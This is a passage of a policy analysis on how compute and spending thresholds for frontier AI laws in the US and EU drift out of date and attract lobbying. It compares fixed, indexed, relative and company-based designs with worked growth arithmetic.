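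AI safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also have preempted some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder to stop a dangerous release. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

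The two criticisms are compatible because the draft combined a threshold ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's with weaker powers over the models it covered. Such a bill could cover many developers and still do little about the most dangerous model. A low threshold therefore seems a poor measure of how strict a law is. Safety advocates had less reason to defend 10^25 when they disliked how the draft would regulate models above it.

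### The proposals of late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three stronger bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Developers could therefore still have to follow the state thresholds if Congress passed one of these bills.

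The bills differ in how much a covered developer would have to do. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Being just above the threshold would burden a developer far more under the first two bills than under California's law, where crossing it can mean little more than publishing a short report. Companies would have much stronger reasons under those two bills to ask for a higher threshold or a narrower definition of what counts toward it.

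Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also limit compute directly, rather than use it only as a trigger for regulation. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or of development inputs such as training compute. These limits could change from year to year without affecting who must comply with the rest of the law.

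Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they will grow by a factor of

4.5^1.5 ≈ 9.5

in that time. A fixed compute threshold would therefore lose almost nine tenths of its level relative to the largest run before most of the duties began. The delay would also give opponents a long period to lobby for changes, as it did with the tax form for online sellers. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the bill's biggest problem, though the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

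### Whether copying entrenches a number

The history of 10^26 gives some support to the idea that copying a number into other laws protects it from change. The threshold outlasted both the order that introduced it and the veto of the first state bill that used it. Legislators then weakened much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act without raising the compute threshold. South Korea's government also adopted 10^26, in a decree under its AI Basic Act, to determine which systems are subject to extra safety duties. Unlike an American state, that government can change the number without a vote in the legislature.

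When states copy the same threshold, it becomes harder for any one of them to change it, partly because developers sell their models across the whole country. If Illinois raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model at 2 × 10^26 would still have to comply in California and New York, and would save little unless those states raised their thresholds too. If one state lowered its threshold instead, developers might have to follow the stricter rule everywhere, so they would have good reason to oppose the change.

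The same effects make a federal law more attractive to companies, since preemption could replace three state thresholds at once. Copying a threshold from state to state therefore protects it less against a federal change than against one in California or New York. The advocacy groups that fought preemption in 2026 were in effect also defending the state thresholds, although they said more about the states' freedom to pass stronger laws.

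A widely used number can also serve as a reference point. Sacks could present 10^25 as excessive partly because every American law on frontier models already used 10^26. Someone who proposed 10^27 would have to explain why three states had set the number too low. In Europe, the American number works against the existing threshold of 10^25, because companies that want relief can ask for 10^26 instead of inventing a number.

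But the dollar thresholds have kept changing. In two years, California legislators went from $100 million in training costs to $100 million in revenue and then to $500 million, and New York dropped its own spending test. Congress's main draft started with a $500 million threshold and switched to a combination of revenue and AI spending within seven weeks. Each change affected which developers owed the strictest duties, even though the compute threshold stayed at 10^26. Lobbyists had little reason to attack that threshold while they could exempt smaller companies by changing the dollar tests.

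Epoch AI's forecasts show that copying the 10^26 threshold has not protected it from drift. California's review is the only state procedure clearly designed to address this, and it can only produce recommendations. If the department recommends a different number in January, California legislators will have to decide whether better coverage is worth having a different threshold from New York and Illinois.

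## Design choices for frontier AI triggers

California's technology department must soon recommend whether to keep 10^26 FLOP as the threshold. Legislators can also decide who may revise the threshold, how often, and whether it applies to models or to companies. These choices affect how quickly a threshold becomes outdated and how easily companies can get it raised, and many of them reduce one problem but worsen the other.

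The design of a threshold depends largely on what it is meant to track. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked outside experts what that should be. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend covering only the ten to twenty most advanced models. They advise against tracking a fixed level of capability, because that would require measuring how quickly training methods improve at the scale of the largest models, and the experiments would be prohibitively expensive.

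### Where the number sits and who can move it

A number in a statute is hard to change quietly, which protects it from lobbying but also keeps it in place after it is out of date. Guidance is much easier to update, as the Commission showed with its threshold for general-purpose models. But companies then have to persuade only a few officials, and hardly anyone else may notice.

In the United States, an agency can't replace a number that Congress wrote into a statute. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also explains that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and that they expect Congress to clearly authorise major agency decisions. A law that lets an agency set the threshold should therefore state plainly that the agency may also change it, how often and in which direction.

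Legislators can also make the political choice themselves by writing a formula into the law, so that officials only calculate the resulting number, as in the Digital Services Act. An AI law could set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which would leave officials little discretion for companies to lobby over.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary for AI Security more discretion, but only to raise the thresholds. The bill required the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on companies, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

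Erben and colleagues offer the best defence of such a rule. They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because this could bring in many older models that regulators do not want to examine. The law could avoid this by applying the lower threshold only to models whose training began after the change was announced. Erben and colleagues mention such a condition but warn that it would complicate the rules considerably.

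The July bill required a review at least every two years. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they grow about 20-fold in two years. The bill required the Under Secretary to publish a decision and its basis even when leaving the thresholds unchanged, whereas Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission leave the 10^25 threshold in place without explanation. The history of the computer export limits suggests, though, that publishing reasons may not achieve much by itself.

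A deadline for reviewing a threshold has more force if the law also determines what happens when officials miss it. But any default gives someone a reason to delay. If the threshold rises automatically when a review is late, companies just above it gain from slowing the review with lawsuits and long comments, while safety advocates who fear an increase gain from the same tactics if the threshold stays where it is.

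### Automatic, periodic and continuous revision

Erben and colleagues compare three methods of keeping a threshold current.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | A formula ties the number to the largest known training runs | It keeps pace without a new decision | Developers find it hard to plan; leading companies can influence the number through what they disclose; the formula ignores better algorithms |
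| Periodic | Officials consult and decide once or twice a year | Officials have time to weigh the evidence | Developers can time projects and disclosures around reviews; a year may be too long |
| Continuous | A permanent expert body changes the number when necessary | Officials build up expertise and can react quickly | It takes many skilled staff; developers may suddenly face new duties; companies can still disclose information strategically |

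They tentatively favour continuous assessment and also suggest formal reviews twice a year. Since a large training run takes two to six months, they want regulators to publish a non-binding range for future thresholds so that developers can plan. They would also set each new threshold high enough to last the six months until the next review, which means allowing for about twofold growth.

Continuous assessment works only if the regulator wants to use its power. Article 51(3) already lets the Commission amend the threshold at any time, but it has not done so, although this study recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025. The unit that supervises advanced models also has only 36 people, and their workload is hard to predict. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

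Researchers disagree about whether fixed or moving thresholds are easier to game. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, and argues that companies find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one. Erben and colleagues worry more that leading companies will shape a moving threshold by choosing what to reveal. Both concerns are plausible because they apply to different companies. A small developer can't easily stay just below a number that may have moved by the time training ends, while the developer with the largest training run can influence the number directly. There is good evidence that banks bunch below fixed thresholds, but little evidence yet on how AI developers respond to either kind.

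*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also borrows the idea that requirements should tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax in calmer periods. A threshold tied to the largest training run does the opposite. If a company's new run is ten times as large as the previous record, the threshold rises tenfold, and other models fall below it just when regulators understand the technology least. Capping the threshold's annual rise would reduce this problem.

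### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe how a relative threshold could work. Every three months, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and, until the next update, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the current threshold, but a six-month training run could still end under a different one.

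Their forecasts for 2025 to 2028 are remarkably steady:

| Minimum compute, relative to the largest run | New models covered each year (median) |
|---|---|
| About a third | 6–8 |
| A tenth | 14–16 |
| About a thirtieth | 20–24 |

The 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^26 by the end of 2028 accumulate over several years, so comparing them with the 14 to 16 models in the middle row would be misleading. Subtracting each year-end median from the next gives roughly 7 new models above 10^26 in 2025, 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. A relative threshold of a tenth would therefore have covered about twice as many new models as the fixed one in 2025, but would cover less than half as many in 2028.

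The forecast is steady largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for AI, assume that developers spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release, and divide that share among models of different sizes, assuming the pattern of 2017 to 2023 continues. As long as it does, the number of models near the top hardly changes. When they applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the real counts all fell within their 90% intervals, but the intervals were wide. In 2021, for example, 19 models came within a tenth of the largest, against a median estimate of nine. For future years the interval runs from 6 to 35 models, so the forecast supports "a few dozen at most" better than "about 15".

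To apply a relative threshold, a regulator has to know the size of the largest run. Ansari points out that the jurisdictions with compute thresholds rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. If the leading developer keeps a huge run secret, the threshold will be too low for everyone else. Publishing a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run also reveals that run's size, which is a commercial secret. Regulators could reduce both problems by basing the threshold on the average of several large runs or, as Erben and colleagues suggest, on the overall trend.

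### A fixed line and an indexed line over three years

Suppose that the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and that the record grows 4.5-fold a year. A fixed threshold of 10^26 starts at a tenth of the largest run. After three years the largest run is

10^27 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9.1 × 10^28 FLOP,

so the fixed threshold has fallen to about 1/900 of it. If the law instead raises the threshold 4.5-fold each year, it reaches 9.1 × 10^27 and is still a tenth of the largest run.

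This kind of indexation relies on a forecast, because legislators have to choose the rate in advance. If the threshold rises by a factor of r each year and the largest run grows by a factor of g, then after t years

threshold ÷ largest run = 0.1 × (r ÷ g)^t.

The table gives the result after three years for different rates of growth:

| Actual yearly growth of the largest run | Fixed threshold | Threshold raised 4.5-fold a year | Threshold raised threefold a year |
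|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | about 1/900 | 1/10 | about 1/34 |
| Threefold | 1/270 | about 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Twofold | 1/80 | above the largest run | about 1/3 |

If growth slows to twofold a year, the threshold that rises 4.5-fold a year passes the largest run after about 2.8 years. The law then covers no models until Congress or the EU's legislators act. An index that rises too slowly only brings in some extra models. Legislators who are unsure about growth should therefore choose a rate towards the low end of the estimates, which run from about 3.3-fold to 4.6-fold a year. In this table, a threshold that rises threefold a year stays fairly close to a tenth of the largest run.

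A threshold based on the largest measured run stays at a tenth of that run in every row, if the measurements are right. Legislators could also combine the two approaches, raising the threshold at a fixed rate but never above a tenth of the largest verified run. With twofold growth, the cap would keep the threshold at 8 × 10^26 after three years.

None of these formulas measures whether a model is safe. With 4.5-fold growth, the fully indexed threshold ends at nine times the compute of the largest run at the start. A developer could then use the same compute as that run, build a more capable model with better training methods, and not trigger any obligations. Indexation therefore suits a duty to study the newest models better than a duty to guard against a known danger, such as the theft of a model that can help make biological weapons.

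### Combining compute with money

American legislators usually join a compute threshold to a financial one with "and", so the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both. Casper and colleagues recommend "or", so that exceeding either a cost threshold or a compute threshold triggers the duties.

One argument for separate thresholds on compute and data spending is that developers can partly exchange one for the other. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot. A company close to one limit could change the mix to stay below it. Separate thresholds also help when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because it may not know how much compute was used to produce them but will know how much it paid.

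The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how often the law needs updating. If a developer must meet both the compute and financial tests, an outdated compute threshold does limited damage because the financial test still excludes small developers. If meeting either test is enough, a fixed 10^26 threshold would gradually bring in start-ups as computation gets cheaper, so the law needs more frequent updates.

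A law that covers companies meeting either a revenue test or a compute test is harder to weaken with one amendment than a law that requires both. When California raised its revenue threshold to $500 million, companies below that figure were exempt from the strictest duties no matter how much compute they used. If meeting either test had been enough, the change would have exempted only companies that were also below the 10^26 compute threshold. But accepting either test covers more companies, and each of them has a reason to lobby.

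Legislators can also set separate thresholds for different dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that one threshold could cover general capabilities and others could cover specific risks. For example, a specialised biological model might need far less compute than a chatbot, so it could have its own lower threshold, as in President Biden's 2023 order.

The definition of spending also needs care. The July bill added up AI spending over 36 months and repeated the test on the first day of every month, so a company couldn't escape by shifting an expense from December to January. But the total included spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could have stayed out of the middle tier by spending less on safety. Exempting safety work, as Casper and colleagues propose, would remove this incentive.

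### Rules for companies instead of models

Training compute was a better measure when developers spent nearly all of it on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the old share at roughly 99% and cite later industry estimates that 10% to 20% of training compute goes to the stages after pre-training. These later stages can improve a model a great deal for the compute they use, and so can extra computation when the model answers questions. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing rules, found none that attach duties to the computation a model uses after training.

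Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

Regulating AI companies rather than individual models would let the law address risks that don't come from any one model. A spy could steal a method for training much better models, or an employee could sabotage a company's security systems. A developer could also combine several models that are each below a compute threshold but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory,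 so regulating medicines one by one makes more sense.

A company threshold also avoids some awkward questions about which models count. Suppose an AI model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a smaller model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the smaller model should be subject to the same duties, and whether it matters if people did half the work on the design. They could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently.

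Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. The difference may be smaller than they suggest. Epoch AI estimates that spending on hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled each year. If total AI budgets grew at that rate, a fixed $1 billion threshold would fall tenfold relative to the biggest budget in

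1 ÷ log₁₀(3) ≈ 2.1 years,

compared with about 1.5 years for a compute threshold. Their argument is stronger when applied to the number of companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 came from only 12 developers, so a company threshold can fall well behind the leaders and still cover a short list.

There is little reason to think a company threshold would be safer from lobbying. Congress raised Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold, which applied to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators would find spending easier to follow than technical change. That would help them update the number, but it would also help lobbyists argue for raising it. Companies could also dispute the definition. The sample text covers only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad abilities at roughly human level, so a company could argue that it is building something narrower.

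The most serious gap is that the threshold can miss cheap but dangerous models. A small company that distils a leading model might spend a few million dollars and never come near the threshold, so Bommasani and colleagues' warning about small developers still applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this gap because they want to spare start-ups and concentrate officials' limited attention. That is reasonable for rules on a company's internal security, but riskier for tests that should happen before anyone releases a dangerous model.

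### Designation and capability tests

A regulator can partly correct any bad threshold if it can add models below it and exempt models above it, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Erben and colleagues cite this power as a reason why the compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect. A company that can win an exemption for its own model also has less reason to lobby for a higher threshold for everyone, but officials then face a series of separate disputes. The Commission took five months to examine four services under the Digital Markets Act, and would struggle to examine the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

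Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes using a model's number of users to help decide which models to designate. As CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains, developers would report their user numbers every month, and those with only a few thousand users would be exempt. This could catch an older model that millions of people still use but that is far behind the leaders in compute. But it would also cover more companies, and regulators would need expertise in subjects such as misinformation. Zalando's case suggests that companies would also dispute who counts as a user.

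A trigger based on tests for dangerous capabilities doesn't become outdated when training becomes more efficient, because the tests measure what the model can do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Dangerous abilities may also appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to measure. And a law meant to help governments find out which capabilities are dangerous can't easily depend on their already knowing.

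These objections are much weaker if compute serves as a first filter for testing. A developer above the compute threshold then can't avoid the law by staying ignorant of what its model can do, especially if outsiders run the tests. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that testing by the American and British government institutes, and the risk levels in companies' own safety frameworks, could help people agree on which tests to trust. Test results can also help enforce the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues want regulators to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer may have under-reported its compute or found a more efficient method, and a regulator would want to know about either.

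### Light duties at a low line

Legislators can also set a low threshold that requires little more than a notification and keep the expensive duties for a higher one. The low threshold then does little harm if it becomes outdated. If it is set at 10^26 and 81 models exceed it by the end of 2028, developers would have to file 81 notifications rather than complete 81 full safety assessments.

The forms would also help keep the higher threshold current, because the regulator would learn from them how large the biggest runs are. A relative threshold can't work without this information. Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates of each run, one based on the chips they used and one based on the size of the model and its data. These estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, so a large gap would be a warning sign.

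A low threshold with light duties may also attract less lobbying, as California's compute threshold attracted less than its revenue test. But companies have a reason to resist even light duties, because legislators could later add heavier ones for everyone who already has to file. Legislators could address this by putting the notification duty in a separate section with its own threshold, so that new duties don't automatically apply to every company that files.

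### Three complete designs

The AI Act and the July FRONTIER Act are complete designs, and the choices above suggest a third. (Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act added a federal minimum standard and a new category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, so the comparison applies only to the July version.)

The third design would work as follows:

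- Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP notifies the regulator and reports the compute used.
- Heavier duties apply to models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest verified run, and to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI development.
- The regulator recalculates the relative threshold twice a year, but it can rise at most threefold in a year.
- The regulator can designate a dangerous model below the threshold and has to publish its reasons.

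If the largest run starts at 10^27 and grows 4.5-fold a year, the AI Act's threshold falls from 1/100 of the largest run to about 1/9,100 in three years, unless the Commission acts. The FRONTIER Act's threshold falls from 1/10 to about 1/900 unless the Under Secretary raises it, although the Act's financial tests still limit who has the heavier duties. In the combined design, the threshold for heavier duties rises to 2.7 × 10^27, about 1/34 of the largest run. If growth slows to twofold a year, that threshold stays at 1/10 of the largest run.

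| Design | Stays current? | Basis | Resists lobbying? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Poorly, though designation can correct single cases | Evidence: the Commission hasn't changed 10^25 despite nearly two years of requests | Well so far | Evidence, but from a short period |
| July FRONTIER Act | Moderately, because of the financial tests; it can't adapt to more efficient training | Reasoning | Poorly, since a review can never lower a threshold | Reasoning, with some support from export limits |
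| Combined design | Well, if regulators can verify the largest runs | Arithmetic, plus Kumar and Manning's forecast | Moderately; companies would fight over the formula and the definition of spending | Reasoning, with some support from merger thresholds |

The AI Act's good result on lobbying is open to some doubt, because the threshold may have survived either because the Commission resisted pressure or because it didn't get around to a decision. The record so far fits both explanations. The evidence from merger thresholds is more reassuring, but those are indexed to national income, which no company controls, while the combined design depends on a figure that a handful of companies report about themselves.

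It also has more parts than the other two, and companies can attack each one. Removing the spending test, for example, would exempt every large company whose models are just below the relative threshold, even though it would look like a minor simplification. Some parts might be dropped before enactment, as the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage was.
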